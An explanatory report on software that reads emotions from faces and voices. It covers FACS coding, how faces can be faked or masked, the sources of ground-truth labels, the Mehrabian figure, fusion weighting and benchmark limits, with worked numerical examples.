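# Emotion recognition from facial expressions, and how far expressions can be faked or masked

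## What is facial emotion recognition?

Facial emotion recognition means assigning an emotion label or score to a face in an image or video. The term usually refers to software, though people routinely do the same thing by eye. It is part of affective computing, the design of machines that detect, interpret, respond to or simulate human emotion. Most work in that field analyzes the face, often together with the voice.

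Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the field of affective computing. In *Affective Computing*, Picard (1997) defined it as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". She proposed that engineers give computers the ability to recognise emotions, to express them and in some cases to "have" them (her quotation marks). She drew on neuroscience to argue that emotion takes part in perception and decision-making, so an intelligent machine could hardly do without it. She expected uses in teaching, information retrieval, entertainment and preventive medicine, but admitted that basic questions, such as what emotions are and what causes them, were still unanswered. In a later article with the same title, Picard (2010) recalled that the idea had once seemed ludicrous and that attitudes had since changed a great deal.

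Psychologists use the software to measure faces faster than human observers can. One program, FaceReader, classifies 20 types of facial movement frame by frame, according to Noldus' *FACS Guide*. Marketers film people to gauge how they react to products, a use that *Automated Face Analysis for Affective Computing* (Cohn and De la Torre, 2014) lists alongside teaching and mental health. Designers of social robots build the software in so that the robots can respond to a person's mood, and *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction* (Fu, 2025) covers cases from education, medicine and the service industry.

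Facial emotion recognition programs differ in what they return. Cohn and De la Torre distinguish between judging the message of a face and describing its signs. A program that judges the message returns a label such as "angry", while one that describes signs returns something like "brows down, lips pressed together" and leaves the meaning open. Other programs rate the face on scales, typically from unpleasant to pleasant and from sleepy to aroused, which works well for gradual changes but makes it hard to tell pride from joy. Judging the message assumes the most, because it treats the face as a direct read-out of emotion. Cohn and De la Torre call that assumption problematic and point out that, without context, the exaltation of winning a hard match and the rage of losing one can be hard to tell apart.

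### The Facial Action Coding System

Researchers who describe signs mostly use the Facial Action Coding System (FACS). The American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published it in 1978, building on the work of the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö, and revised it with Joseph Hager in 2002. Its basic element is the action unit (AU), a visible facial movement that corresponds to the contraction of one muscle or a small group of muscles. Each AU has a number, which serves only as a label. AU1 raises the inner corners of the eyebrows, and AU12, the main movement in any smile, pulls up the corners of the lips. There are between 33 and 44 action units, depending on the version.

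In the guide *FACS Background*, Rosenberg, a psychologist who trains coders, stresses that coders record which units moved, without judging what the person feels. Any interpretation comes afterwards. She avoids calling these movements "expressions" because the word implies that they express an internal state, and she thinks most facial behaviour probably doesn't.

To code a clip of a shop assistant smiling at a rude customer, a coder watches it at normal speed, then in slow motion, then at normal speed again, because very brief or faint movements can be almost impossible to find in slow motion alone. The Paul Ekman Group's *FACS Final Test Instructions* tell the coder to ignore anything already on the face in the starting frame, such as a furrowed brow, unless it grows stronger. The coder then finds the apex, the point of greatest contraction, and lists every action unit present. If the assistant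 is talking, the coder enters a separate code for speech and disregards her parted lips and moving jaw. A raised upper lip counts during speech only if it outlasts a syllable or its peak includes a pause.

Coders also give each unit a letter for intensity, from A (a trace) to E (the maximum). UC San Diego's *FACS Visual Reference* reproduces the criteria. For AU4, the brow lowerer, a B requires the brows to come down slightly or draw together slightly, and any permanent wrinkle between them must deepen. A C requires both movements, at least one of them marked; for a D, at least one must be severe. The assistant's smile might be coded as 4B + 6B + 12C, meaning a slight lowering of the brows, a slight raising of the cheeks and a marked pull at the corners of the lips.

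Some action units make others harder to see. Raised cheeks (AU6) and tightened eyelids (AU7) both narrow the eye, and AU6 makes AU7 hard to detect. AU6 is part of the standard description of happiness and AU7 is part of the one for anger, so a broad smile can hide some of the evidence for anger even from an expert looking for it.

Facial coding is slow to learn and to do. According to the Paul Ekman Group's *Facial Action Coding System*, a learner needs 50 to 100 hours to work through the 527-page manual and must then pass a test of 34 video clips. Rosenberg puts full coding at about 100 minutes for each minute of video. Expert coders are fairly consistent. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) report in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the evidence on faces and feelings, that expert coders approach a reliability of .80 for individual units, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

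### From action units to emotions

To translate a string of units into a word like "anger", researchers need a second list that matches combinations of units, called prototypical expressions, to emotions. Ekman and Friesen drew up a shortened procedure, EMFACS, in which coders score only moments that contain a combination likely to have emotional significance. Barrett and colleagues give the EMFACS combinations for six emotions and reprint a 2019 list by the psychologist Dacher Keltner and his co-authors.

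| Emotion | EMFACS | Keltner's list | Main features in EMFACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4, 5, 7, 23 | 4, 5, 17, 23, 24 | Low brows, raised upper lids, tight lower lids and lips |
| Disgust | 10 | 7, 9, 19, 25, 26 | Raised upper lip |
| Fear | 1, 2, 5 or 5, 20 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 20, 25 | Raised upper lids with high brows or stretched lips |
| Happiness | 6, 12 | 6, 7, 12, 25, 26 | Raised cheeks and lip corners |
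| Sadness | 1, 4, 11, 15 or 1, 4, 15, 17 | 1, 4, 6, 15, 17 | Raised inner brows, drawn together; lip corners down |
| Surprise | 1, 2, 5, 26 | 1, 2, 5, 25, 26 | High brows, raised upper lids, open jaw |

The EMFACS and Keltner lists nearly agree on surprise but have no action unit in common for disgust. A face on which only AU10 has moved therefore matches the EMFACS description of disgust but no part of Keltner's. Within EMFACS, one version of fear is surprise without the dropped jaw. Two teams can therefore code a face identically and still report different emotions. Researchers also don't always follow the published lists. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of 55 studies on reactions to consumer products, found cases in which the step from action units to emotions did not agree with FACS.

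The idea of a prototype belongs to basic emotion theory, most closely associated with Ekman, in which each of a small number of emotions has a characteristic facial configuration and people's actual expressions vary around it. According to Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, "anger" is a word for many different episodes that the brain puts together from past experience and the present situation, and no single face goes with them. Behavioural ecologists such as Alan Fridlund regard facial displays as tools for influencing other people rather than as direct expressions of feeling. Supporters of the three views have argued for decades.

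### Posed, induced, spontaneous and naturalistic expressions

How the expression in a picture was produced matters a good deal. A posed expression is one a person makes on instruction or by acting, as when a photographer asks a shop assistant to smile for the company website. To get posed faces, researchers either name an emotion for people to show or tell them which facial movements to make without naming one. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, quote Ekman's instructions for disgust, which begin "Wrinkle your nose, let your lips part."

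An induced expression is unprompted, but somebody has arranged the film, task or memory that evokes it. *A psychometric evaluation of the Facial Action Coding System* drew on laboratory studies that used smells, social stress and cues that evoke a craving for nicotine. The shop assistant's smile would be induced if a psychologist had hired an actor to play the rude customer.

An expression is spontaneous if nobody instructed the person to make it, so induced expressions count as spontaneous too. A spontaneous expression is also naturalistic if it comes from ordinary life, with nothing arranged to evoke it, as when a shop's own camera records a real customer. Usage varies, and Dawel and colleagues keep "spontaneous" for expressions in the laboratory and "naturalistic" for those outside it. Posed expressions also differ from the others in their physical form.

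It is tempting to read "naturalistic" as "sincere", but people put on faces for social reasons all the time, and a naturalistic recording will catch them at it. Three terms cover what the assistant may be doing:

- Faking is showing an expression of an emotion that one does not feel. She is merely bored, and smiles as if pleased.
- Masking is covering a felt emotion with the expression of another. She is furious, and smiles.
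- Suppression is holding the face still, or reducing its movement, while feeling an emotion. She is furious, and looks blank.

Masking includes faking, because her smile signals a pleasure she does not feel, but it also hides a feeling she does have. Psychologists explain much of this behaviour by display rules, the norms about which feelings people may show to whom. The expectation that shop staff be pleasant is one such rule. Her smile is still not posed in the sense above, because nobody told her to make that expression at that moment.

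A fake smile isn't necessarily a lie. When a worker smiles at a customer, he may know that she is just being polite, and she may know that he knows. Whether her lip corners rose, whether onlookers would call her happy, whether she felt happy and whether she meant to deceive him are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. A FACS coder can answer only the first.

### Four kinds of ground truth

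Researchers measure a system's accuracy by comparing its output with labels they treat as correct, called the ground truth. For emotion, these labels can come from the instruction given to the person, the emotion that a film or event was meant to evoke, the judgement of observers, or the person's own report.

Suppose psychologists restage the scene in the shop. They ask the assistant to keep smiling whatever happens, then send in an actor whose insults they expect to make her angry. Ten strangers watch a silent clip of the scene, and eight call her happy. Afterwards she says the insults made her sad. An emotion recognition system processes the clip and returns "happy".

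| Ground truth | Label for the clip | The answer "happy" is |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Happiness | Correct |
| Emotion the event was meant to evoke | Anger | Wrong |
| Observers' judgement | Happiness | Correct |
| Her own report | Sadness | Wrong |

On a hundred clips like this one, the same software would score either 100 per cent or zero, depending on where the labels came from. An accuracy figure for emotion recognition therefore means little unless the reader knows the source of the labels. Naturalistic recordings have fewer possible sources, because nobody told the people in them what emotion to show or planned an event to provoke one. Unless someone asks those people how they felt, the labels can only come from observers.

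All four can be disputed. An instruction shows what a person tried to display, but the person may not have felt any emotion. Labels based on the event rely on everyone reacting to it in the same way, which Dawel and colleagues say is untrue. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an electric shock, which may produce irritation or curiosity instead of fear. Self-report comes closest to the feeling itself, and scientists compare it with action units more often than any other measure. Still, people can misjudge their own emotional state, fail to notice it, or lack the words for it.

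Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or neural measure that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers who want to know what someone felt still have to rely on somebody's judgement, which may be the person's own.

Observers' labels need particular care because agreement among observers is easily mistaken for accuracy. A system that matches their labels 95 per cent of the time is good at predicting what onlookers will say, which can be useful, for instance to an employer who cares how staff come across to customers. But it is not yet evidence of what anyone felt. Dawel and colleagues observe that people also agree readily about the emotion in an emoticon, which has no feelings.

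The same researchers tested four widely used collections of mostly posed photographs, which their makers had often validated by observers' agreement. Sixteen people rated each photograph on a scale from completely fake to completely genuine. Averaged over the four collections, 68 per cent of the angry faces and 72 per cent of the disgusted ones fell on the fake side of the scale, compared with 7 per cent of the happy ones. Evidently, people can recognise which emotion a face is supposed to show while doubting that the person feels it. Ground-truth labels that give only the name of the emotion do not record that doubt.

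## Why does research rely on faces and voices?

Emotion recognition systems can use signals such as posture, heart rate, sweat and choice of words, but they most often use the face, followed by the voice. *Emotion recognition and human-robot interaction* (Seijo Barquin, Castano and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 recent studies of how people interact with computers and robots. Of these, 29 relied on vision, mostly of the face, and 15 on speech or other audio. The review's search terms included "expression" and "facial action", which favoured studies of faces. However, the pattern is similar in a review from another field, *Sensing technologies and machine learning methods for emotion recognition in autism* (2024). Of its 65 studies, 41 used facial expressions, 10 used speech and only three used body movement.

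Faces and voices are much easier to record than signals from inside the body, and researchers had data on them earlier. Researchers have also studied these internal signals widely. *Emotion Recognition from Peripheral Physiological Signals* (2026) draws on 386 papers that used the skin's electrical conductance, heart rate or breathing.

### Ekman's photographs and supervised learning

Researchers were interested in faces before emotion recognition software existed. The American psychologist Silvan Tomkins held that emotion shows more quickly and precisely in the face than in the internal organs, much as the fingers move more quickly and precisely than the arm. Paul Ekman built a research programme on this idea, and his best-known experiments used photographs.

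Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* describes a study that Ekman and his colleagues published in 1969. They started with about 3,000 photographs of posed faces and kept those they thought showed a single emotion. Their categories were happiness, surprise, fear, anger, sadness, and disgust or contempt. They cropped the pictures, showed them as slides to people in several countries, and asked each person to pick one of six words in a language they knew. People in the United States, Brazil and Japan mostly picked the intended word, while people in New Guinea did so less often. Ekman took this as evidence that some expressions are universal. Critics replied that the faces were posed and that a short list of words steers people towards the expected answer.

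The design of Ekman's experiment was as useful to engineers as its result. In supervised learning, a program receives many examples with the right answers and adjusts itself until its own answers match. Ekman's participants looked at a cropped face and chose one of six labels. If a program takes the participant's place, the experiment becomes a supervised learning task, with the pictures and labels already supplied. Campolo considers this fit an important reason why Ekman's theory, rather than another, became the basis of the software. A theory in which emotion depends on how a person interprets a situation doesn't supply pictures already matched with answers.

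Computer scientists also studied faces to identify people from photographs, which they had been trying to do since the 1960s. By 1991, Alex Pentland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had helped develop a method that worked on large collections of police mugshots.

The two groups met in 1992 at a workshop for the US National Science Foundation. Ekman's problem was that coding faces by hand was slow. Pentland and other computer scientists thought neural networks might do the coding instead. Their report outlined a network that would learn to distinguish women from men in 30-by-30-pixel images of faces, and proposed extending the method to action units and emotions. They needed a large shared collection of labelled faces, and complained in the report of the "glaring lack" of one.

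Takeo Kanade, Jeffrey Cohn and Yingli Tian published one such collection, Cohn-Kanade, in 2000, and an extended version, CK+, appeared in 2010. CK+ is still heavily used. Seijo Barquin and colleagues found it in 11 of the 60 studies they reviewed, more than any other collection. IEMOCAP, a set of audiovisual recordings from 2008, was second, with 10. In 36 of the studies, the researchers recruited no participants and used only existing data.

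Shared datasets make research cheaper and let people compare results, but they also keep the field focused on faces and voices. Someone with a new method for faces can download CK+ and, within days, have a score to compare with dozens of others. *Emotion recognition from body movement through interpretable motion-aware sequential modeling* gives the large supply of datasets as one reason why most work still builds on vision and audio. Seijo Barquin and colleagues describe two systems that used the same 920 images from CK+, split them in the same proportions and differed mainly in their choice of published network and tuning procedure. Both scored above 98 per cent, but neither was tested on a second dataset. Such studies increase the amount of face-based research but provide little new evidence for using the face.

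### Cameras, microphones and body sensors

Cameras and microphones can record faces and voices without touching anyone, and most phones and laptops contain both. But measuring skin conductance or the brain's electrical activity usually means attaching electrodes. *Modelling Emotions in Face-to-Face Setting* (2025) notes that such recordings often require special equipment and a controlled laboratory, which makes them hard to use on a large scale. D'Mello and Kory (2015), in *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Multimodal Affect Detection Systems*, list "intrusive, expensive, and noisy sensors" first among the field's persistent problems.

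An employer who wanted to monitor a shop assistant's mood with electrodes would have to ask her to wear them all day. The shop's security camera may already be filming her, and it can do so without her cooperation or even her knowledge.

The face and the voice are also a sensible pair because they tend to be unusable at different times, so a system that analyzes both has data to work with more of the time. D'Mello and Kory point out that a system that relies on the voice is nearly useless while a person is silent, and one that relies on the face cannot work when the face is turned away or covered.

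These are good practical reasons to use faces and voices, but they do not show that faces and voices carry more information about emotion than anything else does. People often cite a famous set of percentages to support that claim.

### The "55% face, 38% voice, 7% words" figure

According to a popular rule, 55 per cent of communication is facial, 38 per cent vocal and only 7 per cent in the words. The numbers come from two small experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian and colleagues published in 1967. *How Much Social Meaning Is Nonverbal?*, a summary from Florida International University, describes what the experiments tested.

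Mehrabian and Morton Wiener compared words with tone of voice. They chose three positive words ("honey", "thanks" and "dear"), three neutral ones ("maybe", "really" and "oh") and three negative ones ("don't", "brute" and "terrible"). Two speakers recorded every word in a positive, a neutral and a negative tone, so the word and tone did not match in most recordings. Participants judged the speaker's attitude towards an imaginary listener. Some attended only to the words, some only to the tone and some to both. Those who attended to both relied mainly on the tone.

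He and Susan Ferris compared the effects of tone and facial expression. This time the speakers recorded the word "maybe" in the three tones, and the experimenters played the recordings alongside photographs of positive, neutral and negative faces. The face affected people's judgements more than the tone did. Lapakko (2007), in *Communication is 93% Nonverbal*, adds that the participants were 37 women studying psychology.

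Mehrabian put the two results together in one equation:

Total liking = 0.07 × verbal liking + 0.38 × vocal liking + 0.55 × facial liking

No participant in either experiment weighed words, voice and face against each other, so the equation combines comparisons that different people made under different conditions. According to FIU's summary, it is unclear how Mehrabian arrived at the exact numbers. The experiment on faces also used only one word, "maybe", so the words had little chance to matter.

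In *Silent Messages*, Mehrabian restricts the equation to cases in which people are talking about their feelings or attitudes, such as whether they like someone. He told Lapakko that applying it to communication in general was absurd, and asked how anyone could say that words make up 7 per cent of a message about which desk drawer an eraser is in. Of 79 websites that gave the figure in 2007, Lapakko found that 75 still repeated it without question, and 63 applied it to communication in general.

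Even as Mehrabian interpreted them, the experiments are weak support for reading emotions from faces. They measured how much liking observers perceived when they heard one recorded word and saw one photograph. Nobody asked the speakers what they felt, and they may not have felt what their tones conveyed, since they were producing them on request. The experiments do suggest that a system meant to predict what onlookers will think of a mixed message should consider face and tone.

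### How software combines face and voice

Engineers call combining several channels fusion. In feature-level fusion, or early fusion, a program extracts measurements from each channel, such as how far the lip corners have risen and how high the voice is, and passes them all to one classifier. That classifier can learn combinations, for instance that a broad smile means something different when the voice is hard. In decision-level fusion, or late fusion, each channel has its own classifier, and the program combines their answers by a vote or, if the classifiers return probabilities, by averaging them. Late fusion is simpler to build and works better when a channel is missing, but it combines the answers without the measurements behind them.

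The usual weighted average for a face and a voice is:

P(emotion) = w × P_face(emotion) + (1 − w) × P_voice(emotion)

Here w is the weight given to the face, between 0 and 1. The program calculates this sum for each emotion and returns the one with the highest total.

Suppose a shop assistant smiles at a rude customer while answering in a clipped, angry voice. A face classifier gives "happy" a probability of 0.70, and a voice classifier gives "angry" a probability of 0.65.

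| Emotion | Face | Voice | Fused, w = 0.5 | Fused, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.37 |
| Angry | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.43 |
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With equal weights for face and voice, the program returns "happy". If w, the face's weight, falls below about 0.45, it returns "angry", even though nothing about the assistant has changed. Mehrabian's equation is a weighted sum of the same kind. If an engineer used its proportions for face and voice, w would be 0.59 and the program would return "happy".

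Developers normally choose the weight that gives the best score on labelled clips, so the choice depends on where the labels came from. The best weight will favour the face if the labels came from people who watched the clips in silence, but it may not if they came from the speakers' own reports. Averaging also hides the disagreement between the face and the voice in this clip. A listener might take the mismatch as a sign that she is masking her anger, but a program that averages the two will only give a less certain result, unless someone has designed it to report conflicts.

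Newer systems combine the channels differently. In *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a move from hand-designed measurements to neural networks that learn how to merge the channels, and then to large language models that accept pictures and sound. Such a model can take a clip and a written question and reply with a label, a rating or an explanation. No single weight in the model shows how much it relied on the face, so this is harder to find out.

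### Actors, films and television

Software that uses both faces and voices needs recordings of both, but ordinary people seldom let researchers record them while they are upset. Actors are more willing, and more than half of the 90 systems that D'Mello and Kory examined used acted expressions.

Three widely used collections consist of acted material. For IEMOCAP, researchers recorded pairs of actors performing scripted and improvised scenes. MELD consists of about 13,000 utterances from the American television comedy *Friends*. DFEW has more than 16,000 clips from films. The expressions in film clips are performances, so they count as posed for the purposes of this report, although engineers often describe such clips as "in the wild" because the lighting, camera angles and backgrounds vary far more than they do in a laboratory.

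Performances have a drawback for research on fusion. Actors and directors want the audience to understand the emotion, so the face, the voice, the words and often the music all convey it. Collections of these scenes therefore contain fewer people like the shop assistant, whose face and voice conflict, and when they do, the script usually makes the real emotion clear to the viewer. The ground truth is also limited because nobody can ask a film character how she felt, so the label records either what the actor was trying to portray or what viewers saw.

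### How much a second channel adds

D'Mello and Kory searched selected journals and conferences, reference lists and Google Scholar for articles that reported accuracy both for single channels and for the combination. They settled on 84 articles, published between 2004 and 2013, which described 90 systems. For each system they compared the combined accuracy with that of its own best single channel:

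Gain = 100 × (combined accuracy − best single accuracy) ÷ best single accuracy

The combination did better in 85 per cent of the systems, with an average gain of 9.83 per cent and a median of 6.60 per cent. These gains are relative, so the average gain would take a system from 60 per cent correct to about 66, not 70.

The average gain differed greatly between kinds of data. Systems that used acted expressions gained 12.7 per cent on average, and those that used natural ones gained 4.59 per cent. A system that started at 60 per cent correct would reach nearly 68 per cent with the first gain and not quite 63 per cent with the second. Actors tend to show an emotion in their faces and voices at the same time, which may partly explain the difference, since two clear but imperfect signals of the same emotion are easy to combine.

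The effect of combining face and voice varied widely between systems. One system's accuracy rose from 56 per cent on its better channel to 90 per cent with both. Another, which used natural expressions, was 86 per cent accurate on the face, 40 per cent on the voice and 80 per cent with both. Adding a poor channel can reduce accuracy if the program gives it too much weight.

Even the modest gains may be overstated. Where an article compared several methods of fusion, D'Mello and Kory used the result from the best one. The designers of 62 per cent of the systems also didn't keep the people in the training data separate from those in the test data, so familiarity with a particular person's face or voice could have helped a program. Still, the analysis is hard to improve on as a picture of the field before large neural networks took over, because it compares each system only with itself.

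Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Face Is Not All You Need*, tested how well current models identify emotions when part of the evidence is missing. Their benchmark, MIME, contains 2,000 video clips from social media and four existing collections, including DFEW. In some conditions they degraded the fine detail of the face, in others they degraded the face more severely, and in others they removed the sound or the picture. They asked seven general AI models that accept video, several of them small, cheap versions, to choose among six emotions and "neutral". None of the models had special training for the task.

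They scored the models by weighted F1. For each emotion, F1 combines how often the model was right when it named that emotion with the share of true cases it identified. The weighted version averages these scores, giving more common emotions more weight. A perfect score is 100. The table gives scores for two of the models, one from the Chinese company Alibaba and one from Google.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-27b | Gemini-3.1-flash |
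|---|---|---|
| Everything present | 40.57 | 44.83 |
| No sound | 40.64 | 51.34 |
| No picture | 39.48 | 42.75 |
| Facial detail degraded | 46.81 | 49.82 |
| Facial detail degraded, no sound | 30.75 | 37.31 |
| Face severely degraded | 40.79 | 50.09 |
| Face severely degraded, no sound | 44.43 | 47.33 |

Jia and colleagues found that when facial detail was poor, the Qwen model's score fell from 46.81 with sound to 30.75 without it. Five of the other six models also did worse without sound. The researchers conclude that the voice makes up for an unreliable face.

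The rest of the table makes that conclusion less secure. When the face was severely degraded, so that the voice should have mattered even more, the Qwen model and five others scored higher without sound than with it. The Qwen model also scored higher with facial detail degraded than with everything present, probably because the clips were not equally hard. The reported percentages fit a set of about 158 clips for degraded detail with sound, and a different set of about 208 without sound. Some of the 16-point drop may therefore come from harder clips. Measuring what the sound contributed would require testing the same model on the same clips with and without sound.

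The scores are also low throughout. None of the seven models reached 50 even with every channel available, so the benchmark's comparisons between channels are largely comparisons between poor results.

### What people read from bodies and scenes

Human observers use much more than a face and a voice. In *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (2012), Aviezer and colleagues showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Participants who saw only the body could tell winners from losers, but those who saw only the face could not.

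The researchers then put winners' faces on losers' bodies and losers' faces on winners' bodies. Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013) reports that people mostly judged the feeling by the body, and called it negative when a winner's face was on a loser's body. Viewers who saw a face together with a body thought they could see the pleasure or distress in the face itself. Faces may seem so informative in daily life partly because people rarely see one without a body and a situation, and attribute to the face what they learned from those.

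The finding has held up reasonably well. FORRT's *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication and one with mixed results. In the mixed case, a series of five experiments published in 2026, researchers found the effect again when people judged whether a feeling was pleasant or unpleasant, but only partly succeeded in extending it to other tasks. The finding concerns moments of extreme emotion, when winners and losers alike may grimace and shout, so it does not imply that a mild smile and a mild frown look the same.

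Viewers can also judge a person's feelings without seeing the face or body. In *Tracking the affective state of unseen people* (2019), Zhimin Chen and David Whitney hid a character's face and body in silent videos. They asked viewers to rate, moment by moment, how pleasant the character's feelings were and how aroused the character was. The viewers relied on the setting and on what the other people in the scene did. They agreed closely with one another, and their ratings tracked those of people who could see the character.

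Engineers have also tried to give software the scene around a person. EMOTIC is a collection of roughly 20,000 photographs of people in everyday surroundings. Annotators labelled each person's emotions while looking at the whole picture. EMOTIC's creators then trained a network on both the person and the full image, and it recognised emotions better than a network that was shown only the person.

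These gains need careful reading because annotators who can see a birthday cake tend to call the person beside it happy, and a program that recognises birthday cakes will then match their labels. The program has learned what people usually assume about birthdays, which is often a good guess but doesn't help identify a guest who is miserable. Chen and Whitney's result has the same limit because it shows that viewers agree about what a hidden person feels, but not whether they are right.

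Most software still uses the body and the scene as supplementary cues. Fu's *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* says that posture usually complements the face, the voice or the context. Wu and colleagues sort research on emotion recognition with large language models into seven kinds of task. Facial expressions and audio each have their own category, but body language does not because so few researchers have studied it with these models.

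## How does software turn a face into an emotion label?

Most facial emotion recognition programs go through the same five steps, though some networks merge two or more of them.

| Step | Takes in | Gives out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A whole picture | A box around each face | Misses faces that are covered or turned away |
| Alignment | The boxed face | A levelled, scaled face with landmarks | Puts landmarks in the wrong place |
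| Feature extraction | The aligned face | Action units, or a list of numbers | Misses faint movements |
| Classification | The features | A probability for each emotion | Favours common emotions over rare ones |
| Combining frames | Results for each frame | One label for the clip | Loses brief expressions |

Mistakes in the early steps affect the final label. Many classifiers have no option for "this is not a face", so if the detector draws its box around a patterned cushion, the program will assign the cushion an emotion.

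Designs differ mainly in the middle steps. Some programs measure action units and translate them into emotions, and others use a neural network that goes from pixels to a label. Researchers have recently begun to show the face to a general AI model and ask it a question.

### Finding and aligning the face

*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that runs in real time on an ordinary processor. Its detector draws a box around each face and gives a confidence score. The program then aligns the face by rotating and scaling it so that the eyes and mouth sit in roughly the same place in every picture. Otherwise the later steps could mistake a tilted head for a change of expression.

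Next, a network locates landmarks, fixed points such as the corners of the lips. It estimates how likely each landmark is to be at each position in the picture, then averages the positions, weighted by those probabilities. On a standard set of photographs with 68 landmarks, the average error was 2.87 per cent of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. That is two or three millimetres on an adult face, which may be too coarse to capture the faintest movements. OpenFace 3.0 therefore passes on measurements from the face as a whole along with the landmarks.

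Turned heads make every later step harder. Hu and colleagues grouped test pictures from AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the web, by head angle. A specialised emotion network correctly labelled 62.7 per cent of nearly frontal faces but only 57.4 per cent of those turned more than 45 degrees. OpenFace 3.0's accuracy fell less, from 60.2 to 58.6 per cent. Its developers think it benefited from also being trained to estimate where people are looking, because the pictures for that task included many turned heads.

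### From action units to an emotion

A program built on the Facial Action Coding System first decides which action units are present. Several can occur at once, so it gives each one its own probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the network's score for that unit, and this function, the sigmoid, converts any score to a value between 0 and 1. The program counts a unit as present if its probability passes a threshold, usually 0.5. It then compares the units it finds with a list of prototypical expressions, such as EMFACS, or passes them to a second classifier trained to recognize the combinations from examples.

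This design lets a user check the result. If a program reports anger because it found lowered brows and tightened lips, anyone can look at the picture and check for both. But errors accumulate. Suppose a program detects each of the four units in the EMFACS prototype for anger 80 per cent of the time. If its misses are independent, it will find all four in only 41 per cent of the faces that show them.

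Real detectors are often worse than that. OpenFace 3.0 has an F1 score of about 60 out of 100 for action units on two standard collections, and the best specialised system that Hu and colleagues list reaches 66. Some units are much harder to identify than others. *FEALLM* (2025) cites a manual check of action unit labels generated by a GPT model. The average F1 was 76, but the score for AU10, the raised upper lip, was only 58.1. That movement is a sign of disgust, so a program that relied on those labels could easily miss disgust or report it wrongly.

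### A network trained on labelled faces

The second design leaves out the named movements. A neural network passes the pixels through many layers of simple calculations, and the last layer returns a score for each emotion. Training all the layers together, from pixels to label, is called end-to-end training. Just before the last layer, the network has reduced the face to a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers have no agreed meaning, so a user can't inspect them like a list of action units.

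Many teams reuse a network that somebody else has trained. In *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition*, Savchenko and Tsypliakova (2026) used a network trained on AffectNet's still photographs to produce embeddings for video frames. They then trained only a small classifier on those embeddings, using 585,317 labelled frames from 248 videos.

To turn scores into probabilities, the network uses the softmax function:

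p_k = e^(z_k) ÷ (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_C))

Here z_k is the score for emotion k and C is the number of emotions. The exponential makes every score positive and widens the gaps between them. Dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. So, unlike the action unit probabilities from the sigmoid, the probability of fear can rise only if the probability of some other emotion falls.

Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is, and the usual one is cross-entropy:

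L = −(y_1 ln p_1 + y_2 ln p_2 + … + y_C ln p_C)

The label y_k is 1 for the correct emotion and 0 for the others, so the loss depends only on the probability the network gave the correct emotion. If that probability was 0.59, the loss is about 0.5. If it was 0.01, the loss is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. After each batch of faces, the training procedure adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss.

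The network will use anything in the picture that helps it match the label, including shortcuts such as treating every smile as happiness. It also learns which labels are common. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, pooled 359,189 labelled faces from public sources, of which 41.0 per cent were happy and 3.3 per cent showed contempt. A program that labelled every face happy would be right on about two-fifths of them. To counter this, developers often give mistakes on rare emotions more weight. OpenFace 3.0 makes the weight inversely proportional to how common the emotion is, so in the pooled collection one contemptuous face would count as much as about 12 happy ones.

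### From single frames to a clip

Suppose a camera films a shop assistant for ten seconds at 30 frames a second. A customer slams his fist on the counter, and she looks frightened for half a second. She therefore looks frightened in 15 frames and calm in the other 285. The numbers below are invented.

| Emotion | Score, frightened frame | Probability, frightened frame | Probability, calm frame | Average over the clip |
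|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 3.0 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Surprise | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Neutral | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Sadness | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Anger | 0.0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Disgust | −0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Happiness | −1.0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For the frightened frame, e^3.0 is about 20.1 and the exponentials of all seven scores add up to about 33.8, so fear's share is 20.1 ÷ 33.8 = 0.59. The program recognises that frame correctly, but frightened frames make up only 5 per cent of the clip. The average for fear is therefore 0.05 × 0.59 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.04, and the program labels the clip "neutral". Even a one-second window centred on the fright would give neutral 0.44 and fear only 0.30.

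Developers average predictions across frames because this usually improves the results. When Savchenko and Tsypliakova averaged each frame's probabilities with those of its neighbours, accuracy rose from 51.6 to 55.4 per cent and F1 from 41.40 to 44.85. Most expressions in their videos presumably lasted longer than the occasional misread frame, so averaging removed more errors than it caused. But averaging can also remove a real expression if it is very brief.

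A program could instead pick the frame with the strongest expression. It would label the assistant's clip "fear", but with this method a single bad frame, such as one taken mid-blink or mid-word, could determine the label for a whole clip.

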